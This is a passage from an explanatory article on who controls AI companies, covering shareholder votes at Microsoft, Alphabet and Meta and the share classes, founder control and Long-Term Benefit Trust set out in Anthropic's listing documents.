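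The shareholders behind these proposals did not ask any company to slow down, and a report is much easier to vote for than a delay that would cost money. At Microsoft, where each share has one vote, shareholders who wanted slower development could in principle win. At Alphabet and Meta, they would also have to persuade the founders.

The teacher owns shares through an index fund, so the fund's manager casts the votes. She can ask the manager to support such proposals, or move her savings to a fund that does.

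### Who controls Anthropic

If the teacher bought ten shares in Anthropic's listing, she would have ten votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that it filed before listing, describes five classes of common stock. Only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
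|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The founders' votes also count on shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, even if the company issues more shares, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Any four founders can therefore usually defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, which is roughly a tenth of the company.

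Outside shareholders could still decide a vote if the founders couldn't agree. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' control will also end eventually. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment after a further 450 days.

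For now, the main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it can replace most of the directors who oversee him. Trustees who thought Anthropic was moving too fast could therefore choose a board that would slow it down.

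It is unclear whether they would. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it. Small shareholders have no say in who the trustees are. They also can't elect a director against the founders' wishes, because the founders' votes decide the elections for the remaining board seats.

This arrangement also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to go faster. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its investors' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects, and it warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities as a result. Investors can't vote Amodei out if he delays a model and the share price falls, or if he breaks his promise to pace development. If he does break that promise, the teacher can only sell her ten shares,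 most likely to someone who cares less about it.
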